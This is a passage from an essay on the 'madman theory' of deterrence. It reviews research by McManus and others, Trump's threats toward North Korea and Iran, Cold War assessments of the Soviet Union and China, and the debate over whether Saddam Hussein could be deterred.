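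Seitz and Talmadge are more pessimistic about much the same history. They argue that madman behaviour "rarely, if ever" succeeds, because adversaries miss the message, do not believe it, or believe it and see no point in giving in. Allies can also interfere. In late 1950, after Harry Truman said publicly that he had not ruled out using nuclear weapons in Korea, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, came to Washington uninvited and obtained a promise that Truman would consult Britain first.

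Their case against the theory is strong for Nixon and Khrushchev, but they leave out Hitler's success in 1938. They also concentrate on leaders who were attempting something very difficult. It seems unlikely that a calmer Khrushchev would have got the Western powers out of Berlin either, though nobody knows.

### Disputes, surveys and treaties

Testing whether a reputation for madness usually helps requires more than a handful of famous crises. McManus, Gerard and colleagues (2017), in *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a "Madman" advantage*, searched news reports from 1986 to 2005 and counted how often reporters or the people they quoted described each leader as crazy, insane, irrational, unpredictable or erratic. McManus developed this into a larger study that distinguished leaders with a strong reputation for madness from those with a slight one. She later found that she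 had miscoded the countries' relative military strength, so the results below are the corrected ones from McManus (2020), in *Crazy Like a Fox?*.

She looked first at general deterrence, which means discouraging other states from starting a dispute, defined here as a threat, display or use of military force. In 62,384 observations of pairs of leaders, those with a slight reputation for madness were about 1.4 times as likely to become targets as those with none. The increase was much larger for leaders with a strong reputation. This held when she used only news sources from outside the United States, and when she left out English-speaking Western countries.

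It is less certain that the reputation caused the disputes. Reporters may call a leader mad because other governments are already preparing to confront him. McManus measured reputation a year earlier and accounted for each leader's recent disputes, which reduces this problem but does not remove it. Saddam Hussein also appears in twelve of the twenty observations that most influence the result, many of them from the years just after he invaded Kuwait. Other states had reasons to attack him in 1991 that did not depend on whether they thought he was mad.

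McManus then examined 759 disputes in which one leader had made a threat or used force. The target answered with threats or force of its own about 42 per cent of the time, and was more likely to do so when the leader who started the dispute had a strong reputation for madness. A slight reputation made no clear difference overall, but it helped leaders whose countries held less than about 40 per cent of the pair's combined military strength.

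McManus attributes this to opponents' doubts that a leader who seems mad will keep a promise not to demand more. A powerful country can take a concession and then come back for more, so its opponents need to trust its leader. A weak country is less able to do this, and may benefit if its leader is feared a little. But in the data on general deterrence, weak countries also suffered more from a leader's reputation for madness, so a leader who gains some leverage in a crisis by seeming slightly mad may also face more crises.

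The finding about crises is the less reliable of the two. Leaders with a strong reputation for madness started only about 15 of the 759 disputes (2 per cent). The effect disappeared when McManus averaged reputations over five or ten years. The 2017 version of the research had suggested the opposite, that targets were less likely to resist a leader whom reporters often called mad.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because researchers can change how a leader appears while keeping everything else the same. In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), Schwartz ran five survey experiments and found clearer support for the madman theory than most earlier research had. Seeming mad gave a leader limited advantages over foreign adversaries but significantly hurt the leader at home, which Schwartz thinks could undermine the strategy. Survey respondents do not have to live with a war their choices might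 provoke, so their answers are only a rough guide to what governments would do.

Nixon's experience supports the point that looking mad can hurt a leader at home. He dropped the bombing of North Vietnam partly because of protesters, then hid the alert from the public, which made it harder for Moscow to understand. A democratic leader may have to look mad to foreigners while still looking sane to voters, which is difficult because both groups can usually read the same newspapers.

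Research using McManus's measure also links a strong reputation for madness to the formation of non-aggression pacts, in which states promise not to attack each other. A moderate reputation has no such effect, and even a strong one matters less to states that are far away or have more allies. Neighbours of an alarming leader may want a written promise that he won't attack, and the leader may want to look less dangerous and escape isolation. This fits the idea that seeming mad makes it harder for a leader to reassure other states, although a pact helps only if he has reasons to keep it.

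### Donald Trump's unpredictability

During his 2016 campaign, Trump complained that the United States was "totally predictable". As president, he threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, then met Kim Jong Un the next year. Trump later said people had called his approach crazy but it had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. North Korea did stop testing nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles after 2017. Seitz and Talmadge replied in 2020 that the country may have had no need for more tests, and that its nuclear forces kept growing.

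Trump's first-term policy towards Iran shows more clearly how threats and promises can conflict. In 2018 he withdrew from an agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, although inspectors had certified that Iran was complying. In January 2020 he ordered a drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo said this was part of "re-establishing deterrence", and the American commander in the region later claimed to have restored a "rough form" of it. Iran fired missiles at bases housing American troops and moved closer to being able to build a bomb. By late spring it had cut back some of its provocations in the region, but many observers credited the pandemic and Iran's troubles at home.

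Seitz and Talmadge argue that Iran had little reason to sign another agreement with a president who had abandoned one that Iran was keeping. They also think Trump's threats were less frightening than they sounded. In June 2019 he ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it at the last minute, and he often said he wanted to get out of wars in the Middle East. So Iran could doubt both that he would attack if it defied him and that he would leave it alone if it obeyed.

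Events early in his second term made the first of these doubts harder to maintain. In June 2025, while Israel was bombing Iran, Trump told reporters that nobody knew whether he would join in. A few days later, American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites. His defenders can reasonably say that the strikes made his later threats more believable. But Israel had begun its attack while Iranian and American officials were in negotiations, only days before their next round of talks. Iran therefore had new reasons to doubt that negotiating with Washington would keep it safe.

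Defenders can also point to NATO, whose members agreed that same month to a target of spending 5 per cent of national output on defence and related needs by 2035. Trump had repeatedly cast doubt on whether he would protect allies that spent too little. But Russia's invasion of Ukraine had also given members a strong reason to spend more, and allies who fear losing American protection are in a different position from an adversary who fears an American attack.

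McManus (2025), in a talk also called *Crazy Like a Fox?*, accepted that perceived madness makes a leader's threats more credible, but argued that it also makes promises of peace harder to believe, especially when the reputation for madness is very strong. That seems to fit Trump's record with Iran, though it is harder to say how much of that record has to do with madness. Bombing a country after threatening to bomb it may only show that a leader carries out his threats.

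### When an act passes for the real thing

McManus leaves aside whether a leader is truly mad, because his opponents can respond only to what they believe about him. This helps a leader who is pretending, but it is a serious problem for a government trying to decide whether threats will work on him. Both a truly irrational leader and one who is good at pretending would have outbursts and make wild demands. Lloyd and Nixon, for example, reached opposite conclusions about Khrushchev.

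How a leader acts when his behaviour could harm him is better evidence of whether he is irrational. Khrushchev accepted a summit instead of war over Berlin, and Nixon replaced a bombing campaign with an alert that he hoped few people would notice. Both men cared about consequences. But this test can also mislead. A leader who is irrational only when provoked will behave sensibly most of the time, so a calm record may mean only that nobody has yet provoked him in the wrong way.

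Most of the leaders in McManus's table would not count as undeterrable even if their reputations were accurate. A leader with one extreme aim may ignore threats over that aim but respond to threats over everything else. A leader who always wants more still weighs consequences, so a large enough threat might hold him back. Only a leader who is generally irrational comes close to being undeterrable.

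Her data also give some reason to doubt that leaders with a strong reputation for madness are indifferent to consequences. When other states started disputes with them, these leaders were less likely than others to respond with threats or force, though this result weakens in several of her alternative tests.

A leader who feigns madness too convincingly may cause a false alarm. If his opponents decide that he cannot be deterred and that war with him is coming anyway, they may prefer to fight before he gets stronger. He cannot easily correct the impression, because they may take any sudden reasonableness for a trick.

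Governments can also err by relaxing once they decide a leader is sane. After meeting Hitler in September 1938, Chamberlain told his cabinet that he had seen "no signs of insanity". He may well have been right, but he badly underestimated what Hitler wanted.

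## Adversaries called undeterrable: the Soviet Union, China and North Korea

American officials have doubted that nuclear threats would restrain the Soviet Union, then China, then North Korea. In each case, some officials wanted to attack before the danger grew, but the president decided against it. None of the three states has used a nuclear weapon in war, although the officials who raised the alarm were right about some things.

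### The Soviet Union in 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The following April NSC-68, a paper by a group led by Paul Nitze, head of policy planning at the State Department, warned that Soviet leaders might be tempted to strike "swiftly and with stealth" once they had enough bombs to cripple the United States. The group expected them to have that many around 1954. It based its warning on communist doctrine, Soviet rearmament and Moscow's treatment of eastern Europe. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950 with Soviet backing, many Americans thought the warning had come true early.

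Some concluded that the United States should attack first. In August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, called on Americans to become "aggressors for peace". Orvil Anderson, the general who ran the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week.

George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, the State Department's leading specialists on the Soviet Union, thought Stalin's government cared more about its survival than about conquering the world, and would not risk a general war. Nitze's group also opposed a preventive attack, partly because the bombs available would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning western Europe. President Truman disowned Matthews's speech, the air force suspended Anderson, and the United States rearmed instead of attacking.

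Soviet records that became available in the 1990s suggest that Stalin was wary of fighting the United States. He approved the invasion of South Korea after concluding that the Americans would probably stay out. When they intervened and advanced north, he told Kim Il Sung in October 1950 to prepare to evacuate, and did not send Soviet ground troops to save him. This supports Kennan and Bohlen, but Stalin died in 1953, so nobody knows how he would have behaved with a large nuclear arsenal.

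### Team B and the winnable nuclear war

In 1976 George Bush, then director of central intelligence, asked a group of outsiders to challenge the government's estimates of Soviet nuclear forces. Richard Pipes, a historian of Russia at Harvard, led the group, which became known as Team B and had twelve weeks to do its work. Nitze was one of its advisers. The group's report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), acknowledges that the members were chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies did.

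Team B accused the agencies of mirror imaging, or assuming that Soviet leaders shared the American view of nuclear war as mutual suicide. It pointed instead to Soviet military doctrine, civil defence, hardened command posts and the size of the missile programme. It concluded that Moscow had decided a nuclear war "could be fought and won", and that the threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

Team B wrote that Soviet leaders would be "less deterred than we" from using nuclear weapons as a last resort, and that they acted cautiously whenever the balance of power was against them. This stopped short of calling the Soviet Union undeterrable, because such an adversary still responds to threats if they are larger. Team B also treated Soviet caution as a sign that Moscow was waiting for a better moment, which made its reasoning hard to disprove.

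Pipes took the argument to the public in July 1977 with a *Commentary* article, "Why the Soviet Union Thinks It Could Fight and Win a Nuclear ...". He argued that a country which had lost tens of millions of people to war, famine and purges since 1914 would have its own idea of unacceptable damage. In a talk that October, reported in The Harvard Crimson's *U.S. Defense* (1977), he said the Soviets would lead in almost all aspects of nuclear arms by 1981 or 1982. Pipes (1986), in *Team B*, later explained that he trusted Soviet military journals because censors controlled them so tightly that they had to reflect official thinking. He said their contributors wrote about how to win wars, not about mutual destruction. He also thought that a government which accepted mutual destruction would not have built air defences, civil defences and a missile defence system around its capital.

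Many government analysts disagreed. According to a declassified document published by the State Department, some analysts thought Moscow considered decisive superiority "practical and attainable", while others thought the Soviets saw this as a much more open question. The Senate Intelligence Committee, in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, found that Team B had made some valid criticisms but represented only one segment of opinion. The committee did not try to judge who was right about the Soviet Union.

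Jimmy Carter's administration at first rejected Team B's view. According to a Team B member interviewed by WGBH, a panel appointed by Zbigniew Brzezinski then reached similar conclusions, which led to Presidential Directive 59 in 1980. The directive had American planners prepare for a longer nuclear war and put more emphasis on targeting Soviet leaders and armed forces, to convince Moscow that it could not win.

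As the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers began asking its officers what they had believed. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, compared these interviews with American assessments from the time. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, summarise the results. A 1968 Soviet defence ministry study found that the country could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American attack would kill 80 million Soviet citizens and destroy 85 per cent of industry. When they asked him to press a button, he trembled and asked the defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons would be catastrophic.

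The interviews also suggest why Pipes misread his evidence. Official ideology required that the Soviet Union be able to survive and win a nuclear war, so military writers said it could, but according to the interviews nobody in the leadership believed it. Much of the missile build-up came from arms manufacturers, who produced more weapons than the armed forces requested and resisted cuts because cuts would cause unemployment. American analysts had taken the build-up as evidence of aggressive plans. Soviet officers made a similar mistake when they saw from satellite photographs that American missile silos were poorly protected and close together, and concluded that the missiles were for a first strike.

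Team B was partly right. The Soviet Union did seek superiority, and until Brezhnev renounced the option in 1980, its commanders considered striking first if they saw the United States preparing to attack. American officials came to play down this possibility, which was dangerous because Soviet leaders who dreaded nuclear war might still have fired first in a crisis if they thought an American attack was coming.

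The former officers had reasons to present themselves as peaceful, and they were recalling events from years before. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the study, was not fully persuaded by its account of the arms manufacturers. But the officers described specific studies and exercises, and their accounts are strong evidence against Pipes's central claim. The interviews cover 1965 to 1985, so they provide little evidence about Stalin. The dispute has continued since the Soviet Union collapsed. *From the Archives* (National Institute for Public Policy, 2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and argues that some of the same analytical errors still distort American views of adversaries.

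### China in 1963 and 1964

One adviser recalled John F. Kennedy thinking that China's first nuclear test would probably be "historically the most significant and worst event of the 1960s". *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to reconstruct what his government considered doing about a Chinese bomb.

The alarm came largely from Mao Zedong's casual talk about nuclear war and from a common belief among American specialists that Moscow understood the dangers of escalation better than Beijing did. The columnist Stewart Alsop, who had access to President Kennedy, wrote in 1963 about the "madness of Mao Tse-tung" and said that a "few rather small bangs" would solve the problem. Kennedy had no thorough analysis of how a nuclear China would behave.

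In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff gave civilian officials a list of ways to coerce China, including sabotage, a blockade, air strikes and a tactical nuclear weapon. They doubted that open force was realistic without Soviet help. That July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev was not interested, saying that a nuclear China would become "more restrained" because countries without the bomb shouted the loudest.

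In September Chiang Kai-shek's son visited Washington from Taiwan and proposed a commando raid. Kennedy asked whether 300 to 500 men could reach such distant sites without being shot down, but he did not reject the idea, and a joint group began to study it. Historians disagree about how serious Kennedy was. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, later dismissed the discussions as "talk, not serious planning or real intent", but Burr and Richelson found that the Pentagon had prepared a plan for air attacks.

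Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was meanwhile working on the analysis that Kennedy lacked. By October 1963 he had shortened a first draft of more than 200 pages into a version with broad support from officials in several agencies. He argued mainly that American forces could devastate China while China could not reach the United States. Johnson reasoned that any Chinese leader considering a major attack would have to expect a response that might destroy his new weapons. He thought it "exceedingly unlikely" that China would use nuclear weapons first unless the mainland was under serious attack. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his conclusion that even intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry".

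Johnson did expect political trouble. He thought China's neighbours might try to accommodate it, and Beijing might take more risks in small border operations. He recommended reassuring allies and keeping enough conventional forces nearby to respond to such operations. Robert Komer, a White House official, immediately saw that if China would remain cautious, the United States had less reason to attack.

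In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. He estimated that destroying the known sites would delay China's nuclear programme by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground and might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases, and the United States might not have found every site. Bundy still favoured further work on preventive action, and complained that a paper based on Johnson's views "defused the issue too much".

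On 15 September 1964, Kennedy's successor, Lyndon Johnson, accepted his advisers' recommendation to let the Chinese test go ahead rather than launch an unprovoked attack alone, but he allowed another approach to Moscow. The Soviet ambassador again declined. China exploded its bomb on 16 October and promised that day never to be the first to use nuclear weapons.

The test showed how little the planners had known about their targets. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb and believed a site at Baotou contained the reactor, but the bomb used enriched uranium and Baotou had no such reactor. The uranium plant at Lanzhou, which Robert Johnson had described as possibly "incompleteable", had been producing bomb-grade material since January. A commando raid on Baotou would have risked war without damaging the plant that supplied China's bomb material.

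After the test, George Rathjens, an arms control official, made the best case against Robert Johnson's study. He argued that losing two or three major cities would devastate the United States far more than China, so the asymmetry might matter less than Johnson thought. China has nevertheless behaved much as Johnson predicted, and Burr and Richelson judge his forecast far more accurate than the fears of Kennedy and Bundy. But a nuclear China was still willing to provoke a much stronger nuclear power. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March 1969, and that August Moscow threatened China's nuclear sites, although both sides stopped well short of a major war.

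Mao ordered work on a nuclear bomb in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands near Taiwan, and a second crisis in 1958 strengthened his resolve to build it. The Americans saw the programme as evidence of aggression, while Mao thought that even a few weapons would raise China's standing against the United States, which already had many.

### North Korea in 2017

North Korea tested its first intercontinental missiles in July 2017. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, had written that the United States could tolerate a nuclear North Korea as it had tolerated the Soviet arsenal. On 13 August H. R. McMaster, who held the same job under Donald Trump, said on ABC television that she was wrong. He asked how "classical deterrence theory" applied to a regime like North Korea's, citing its brutality towards its own people, its threats to its neighbours,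 and the murder of Kim Jong Un's half-brother with nerve agent at a Malaysian airport.

This was weak evidence for McMaster's suggestion. Stalin and Mao had killed far more of their own people, yet nuclear threats appear to have restrained both. A ruler who murders relatives to protect his position plainly values it, so others can threaten it. McMaster's better argument was his concern that Kim wanted the weapons for blackmail, to push American forces out of South Korea and eventually reunify the peninsula on his own terms.

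Yong Suk Lee, a senior official in the CIA's Korea Mission Center, gave the contrary view in public that October. He saw "clarity of purpose" in Kim's conduct and said that Kim wanted to rule for a long time and die peacefully in his own bed. He did not expect him to wake up one morning and decide to attack Los Angeles. Mike Pompeo, then the CIA's director, shared some of McMaster's concern about what Kim might try to gain by coercion. The two views were closer than they sounded, because an adversary can be rational and unwilling to start a nuclear war while still using nuclear weapons to intimidate others.

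The White House considered a limited strike to show Kim that it was serious. Victor Cha argued against the idea in January 2018, after the White House had dropped him as its candidate for ambassador to South Korea. He asked why a strike would deter Kim from hitting back if Kim was undeterrable. Supporters of a strike had to assume that Kim was too reckless to trust with nuclear weapons but careful enough not to retaliate. Trump chose sanctions and then a summit.

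No North Korean archive has opened to settle the argument. In January 2023 the US National Intelligence Council estimated that through 2030 Kim would most likely continue to use his nuclear arsenal for coercion, and was much less likely to go to war to seize territory. But in January 2024 Robert Carlin and Siegfried Hecker, who had long experience of North Korea, wrote that they believed Kim had made a strategic decision to go to war. Later that year Kim sent thousands of troops to fight for Russia against Ukraine. In September 2025 he said he was open to talks with Washington if it dropped its demand that he give up his nuclear weapons. By late 2026, more than nine years after McMaster's interview, North Korea had not used a nuclear weapon.

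### Rogue states and Powell's reply

McMaster's doubts echoed an older argument about "rogue states", the American term for hostile, often isolated regimes that seek weapons of mass destruction. George W. Bush's administration adopted the argument in its 2002 National Security Strategy, with Iraq and North Korea as its main examples. The strategy said that threats of retaliation were less likely to work against leaders "more willing to take risks, gambling with the lives of their people". It described the Soviet Union, by contrast, as "a generally status quo, risk-averse adversary". Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy defence secretary, had been one of Team B's advisers.

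Keith Payne argued that deterrence could fail against rogue leaders even if they were sane. A leader may reason well from beliefs and values that seem unreasonable to Americans, and American officials usually know too little about him to predict what he will do. Payne concluded that the apparent success of deterrence in the Cold War was no guide to whether it would work against a different adversary. Because one failure could destroy a city, he thought the United States should have missile defences as insurance. Defence officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations added that even a rational rogue leader could threaten American cities to stop the United States from defending its allies. These arguments are hard to dismiss because they assume only that the United States knows little about the leader and that his regime has a lot at stake.

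Powell answers with a model of brinkmanship, in which each side in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear war until one backs down. A state's resolve equals the fraction from the condition for restraint, (G − R) / (G + C). Here G is the state's gain from prevailing, R is its position if it gives in, and C is the harm a nuclear strike would do to it. If G is 10, R is −10 and C is 190, the state's resolve is 10 per cent.

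In this model a rogue is a state with unusually high resolve. Its leaders would be undeterrable only if they preferred suffering overwhelming retaliation to backing down, and Powell sees "little evidence" that leaders of rogue states have this preference.

Powell compares a crisis to an auction in which the bids are amounts of risk. The side that bids more wins, but both sides run the risk that the lower bidder was willing to accept. If both know which is more resolute, the other gives way at once and there is no crisis. The danger comes when each thinks it may be the more resolute. Even then, they bid cautiously. In one of his examples, a state with a resolve of 10 per cent runs a risk of only about 1.5 per cent.

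A more determined rogue state therefore does not always make nuclear war more likely. As the United States sees an opponent as increasingly tough, the danger first rises, because the balance of resolve becomes unclear, and then falls, because the United States stays out. When the regime's survival is at stake, its resolve will usually be greater, so even a small arsenal can deter the United States from trying to overthrow it.

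Missile defence reduces the harm a nuclear attack would do. With the numbers above, a system that halved C would raise American resolve from 10 to 19 per cent, and one that cut C by nine-tenths would raise it to 69 per cent. The United States could then intervene more often and press harder. But against a determined opponent, this would make it less clear which side was more resolute, and so make a nuclear attack more likely. In Powell's model, the chance that a weapon reaches the United States also rises until the defences are extremely good.

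Powell argues well against the claim that rogue states are literally undeterrable. He accepts much of the rest of the argument, including that nuclear weapons would let such regimes restrain the United States. Payne's point about ignorance also holds in Powell's model, where uncertainty about resolve produces crises. Powell and Payne disagree about whether missile defence would help. Powell's figures are illustrative, and he does not try to establish whether any particular state is a rogue.

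### What decades without nuclear use prove

The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for 42 years before it broke up. China has had them for 62 years and North Korea for 20. None of the three has used one in war, which is strong evidence against the idea that any of these governments would attack as soon as it could. If North Korea had had an even chance of using a nuclear weapon each year, the odds against it going 20 years without using one would have been about a million to one.

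The record is much weaker evidence against a smaller danger. If the chance of nuclear use were 10 per cent each year, 20 years without use would still happen about one time in eight. At 2 per cent, China would have had a better than one-in-four chance of going 62 years without using a nuclear weapon. These calculations assume the danger is the same every year, but it is concentrated in crises. Powell quotes the political scientist Richard Betts, who points out that confidence in deterrence comes mostly from the calmer years after the Cuban missile crisis, and that the earlier period looks safe only in hindsight.

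The record does not show that threats prevented nuclear use, either. If Robert Johnson was right, China wanted its nuclear weapons mainly to prevent an attack, and might never have used them first even if nobody had threatened it. The record also leaves out non-nuclear attacks. In 2010 North Korea shelled a South Korean island, and international investigators found that it had also sunk a South Korean warship, killing 46 sailors.

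Nobody has tried to overthrow any of these three regimes by force since it acquired nuclear weapons, so there is no example of how one would behave if it expected that to happen. In September 2022 North Korea passed a law requiring an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers its command system. Kim may be bluffing, but a ruler about to be overthrown would have little to lose by carrying out the threat.

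## Iraq from 1990 to 2003

In March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq to overthrow Saddam Hussein, who had been president since 1979. Supporters of the war claimed that he had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones, and that threats could not be relied on to stop him from using such weapons or giving them to terrorists. Either claim could be true without the other. A ruler may, for example, keep banned weapons for years and never dare to use them. Before the war, though, officials often presented evidence that Saddam had weapons as if it also showed that he would use them.

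Much of the evidence on whether threats could restrain Saddam Hussein came from 1990 and 1991, when he invaded Kuwait and then lost a war to an American-led coalition.

### The invasion of Kuwait

Iraq ended its eight-year war with Iran in 1988 with the largest army in the Arab world and debts it could not pay. Kuwait refused to write off what Iraq owed it and pumped more oil than its agreed quota, which lowered the oil price Iraq depended on. Iraqi troops invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990.

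The political scientist Janice Gross Stein later asked whether the United States had failed to deter Saddam or could never have done so. The answer depends partly on his motives. According to Lawson's *Rethinking the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait*, Stein treated Iraq's military strength and its economic weakness as equally plausible explanations for the invasion. A clear American threat might have stopped Saddam if he was a strong ruler who saw an easy gain, but he had less to lose by ignoring one if he thought his position was crumbling.

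Later research supports the second reading more than the first. *The Origins of the Iraqi Invasion of Kuwait Reconsidered* (Chardell, 2023) finds that Saddam expected about five years of unrivalled American power after the Soviet retreat from world affairs, and feared that the United States and Israel would use those years to destabilise his regime. By the summer of 1990, Kuwait's oil policy had convinced him that its royal family was part of the plot. The political scientist Gregory Gause, whose work is summarised in The Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, similarly thinks Saddam attacked Iran in 1980 and Kuwait in 1990 mainly to counter what he saw as foreign attempts to weaken his hold on power.

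These beliefs gave Saddam little reason for restraint, and he also had little reason to expect punishment. Shortly before the invasion, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told him that the United States had "no opinion" on disputes between Arab states, like his with Kuwait. The State Department had already said that it had no special commitment to defend Kuwait. Mearsheimer and Walt (2003), in *An Unnecessary War*, conclude that nobody tried to deter Saddam from invading Kuwait, so deterrence did not fail there. If they are right, the invasion does not show that he was undeterrable. It also does not settle Stein's question, because Saddam already believed in an American plot and might have taken a sharp warning as proof of it.

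The months after the invasion are better evidence for the pessimists. The United States sent a huge army to Saudi Arabia and told Saddam to leave Kuwait or face war, and he stayed. Forcing an adversary to undo something is usually harder than stopping him from doing it, because he has to give way in public. But Saddam also misjudged the likely result. Amatzia Baram, a historian of Iraq, said at an event summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010) that Saddam was confident his forces could fight the Americans to a standstill and expected them to pull out early because they could not bear casualties.

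Mearsheimer and Walt defend Saddam's judgement. They point out that most Western military experts also expected the Iraqi army to put up a formidable defence, and that Saddam looked for a way out of Kuwait once bombing had badly damaged his forces. They also write that no evidence suggests he failed to weigh his options carefully. That last claim is hard to accept now because, according to Baram, Saddam told his leadership council about the invasion only four hours before the troops crossed the border.

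### Why Iraq held back its chemical weapons

Iraq had used chemical weapons against Iran and against its Kurdish population. In January 1991, about a week before the coalition started bombing, Secretary of State James Baker met the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, in Geneva. Baker brought a letter from President George H. W. Bush threatening severe retaliation if Iraq used weapons of mass destruction, destroyed Kuwait's oil fields, or used terrorism against the United States. Iraq then fired 43 missiles at Israeli cities, all with conventional warheads, and did not use chemical weapons against coalition troops.

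Many Americans concluded that the threat had worked, and senior Iraqi officials later said so too. But Iraq set fire to the oil fields and sent hit squads abroad, and Pollack (2002), in *Why Iraq Can't Be Deterred*, points out that the same letter had warned against both. Since the threat failed to prevent those two acts, it may not be why Iraq refrained from the third, using nerve gas. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because Saddam could reasonably have expected a much harsher response to nerve gas than to burning oil.

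American forces captured millions of Iraqi government records in 2003, including tapes of Saddam's meetings. David Palkki, then deputy director of the archive in Washington that held copies, used them to test three explanations at the 2010 event. The first was that Saddam feared nuclear retaliation. The records show that he took the danger seriously, since his government rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad and dispersed its best troops. But he thought the Americans might use nuclear weapons even if Iraq used no such weapons itself. The second was that he feared provoking the Americans into overthrowing him. He had believed since the late 1970s that they meant to overthrow him anyway.

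Both beliefs weakened the threat, as the condition for restraint implies. Saddam may well have thought that a chemical attack would increase the danger, but the threat had less effect on him than it would have had on a man who otherwise felt safe.

The third explanation was that Iraq could not deliver the weapons, but Hussein Kamel, who ran the weapons programmes, told Saddam that January that the chemical and biological weapons were ready. Pollack notes, however, that UN inspectors later heard that Iraqi engineers knew their missile warheads were very poor, and that the coalition's ground troops advanced so fast that Iraqi units had little chance to use chemical shells. Palkki thinks that deterrence did succeed, but for a combination of reasons.

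Golov (2013), in *Deterrence in the Gulf War*, gives American and Israeli threats a much smaller role in explaining why Saddam did not use unconventional weapons. From the same records, he concludes that Saddam thought he could hit Israel with such weapons and planned to do so under certain conditions, which never arose. Golov warns that the records are incomplete because Saddam told his staff not to document secret weapons work and set up a committee to erase what they had written.

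Saddam described one of those conditions on tape. He expected Israel to answer his missiles with conventional missiles, and said that if Israel went further, "we will use the other warheads". The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) treats this as a deterrence strategy in which chemical weapons were supposed to protect Iraq from nuclear attack while it bombarded Israeli cities with conventional missiles. Saddam had used similar reasoning in April 1990, when he threatened to "make fire eat half of Israel" if Israel struck Iraq first.

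This partly reconciles Golov's and Palkki's accounts. Saddam may never have been about to fire chemical warheads, in which case Baker's letter did not stop him. But he reserved them for the worst case because he expected terrible retaliation if he used them. Leaders who plan this way respond to expected consequences, even if a particular warning did not change their plans.

According to Pollack, Saddam also had a special missile unit under orders to fire chemical and biological warheads at Israel if the coalition marched on Baghdad or Iraq suffered a nuclear attack. He kept the unit secret, so it could not have deterred anyone, and Pollack infers that its purpose was revenge. The coalition stopped well short of Baghdad, so its advance never triggered the orders.

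In October 1994, Iraq moved troops towards Kuwait, apparently to force changes in the UN weapons inspections, and the United States quickly sent reinforcements. Saddam pulled his troops back within days. Mearsheimer and Walt count this as a success for deterrence, although Saddam may have intended only to frighten people.

### The case for war in 2002

After al-Qaeda's attacks on the United States in September 2001, President George W. Bush's administration applied its argument about rogue states to Iraq. In his *Address to the Nation on Iraq From Cincinnati, Ohio* (2002), Bush spoke mostly about Iraq's weapons and its record of hiding them. He then said that Iraq could decide "on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists, and that this risk was "simply too great". In January 2003, he told Congress that "trusting in the sanity and restraint of Saddam Hussein is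 not a strategy" (White House, *Excerpts from the State of the Union regarding Iraq*, 2003).

Bush also argued that Saddam's only possible purpose in taking such risks to keep these weapons was to "dominate, intimidate, or attack". He left out the possibility that a ruler with enemies on several sides might want them for protection. His deputy secretary of state, Richard Armitage, went further and said that Iraq's drive to possess such weapons made their use against Americans inevitable. Record (2003), a former Senate staff member, objected that the administration was coming close to treating Iraq's capabilities and intentions as the same thing, while crediting North Korea with relatively benign intentions.

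Pollack, who had worked on the Persian Gulf at the National Security Council, made a more careful case. He accepted that Saddam wanted to live and stay in power, but argued that he was "unintentionally suicidal" because he repeatedly took enormous risks without recognizing them. In 1974 Saddam attacked the Kurds in northern Iraq even though Iran was arming them, and assumed for no clear reason that Iran would do nothing. In 1980 he invaded Iran because he thought its new government would collapse after a single attack. In 1991 he persuaded himself that the coalition would not attack, or would lose if it did. The Soviet envoy Yevgeny Primakov, who visited him before that war, thought Saddam might not have complete information because people who brought him bad news risked punishment.

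Pollack therefore thought the problem was how likely Saddam believed punishment to be. Saddam might think a punishment unlikely even when everyone in Washington considered it certain, and threatening a harsher one would not help much if he did not believe it would happen.

Some of his examples show Saddam backing down. Iran answered the 1974 attack by sending troops into Iraqi Kurdistan and mobilising its army, and the next year Saddam signed a humiliating agreement that gave Iran disputed territory. In 1994 he also gave way to forces he could see. He was bad at predicting how others would respond, but he could retreat once they had. This fits RAND's advice to rely on forces already nearby.

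Pollack worried most that Saddam would use nuclear weapons to keep the United States out while he conquered or blackmailed his neighbours. He did not expect an immediate nuclear attack. He cited reports that Saddam had said his greatest mistake was invading Kuwait before he had a nuclear weapon. Pollack therefore thought the choice was between fighting Iraq before it had nuclear weapons and fighting it afterwards. An essay on the political science blog Duck of Minerva argues that the main American motive for the invasion was to prevent a suspected nuclear programme from shifting power in Iraq's favour.

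### The case for relying on deterrence

Mearsheimer and Walt published their reply in *Foreign Policy* in early 2003, and the British magazine *Prospect* reprinted it on 20 March, the day the invasion began. They pointed out that Saddam had used chemical weapons only against people who could not answer in kind. They argued that he had no reason to use them against the United States, which could destroy him, unless his survival was already in danger.

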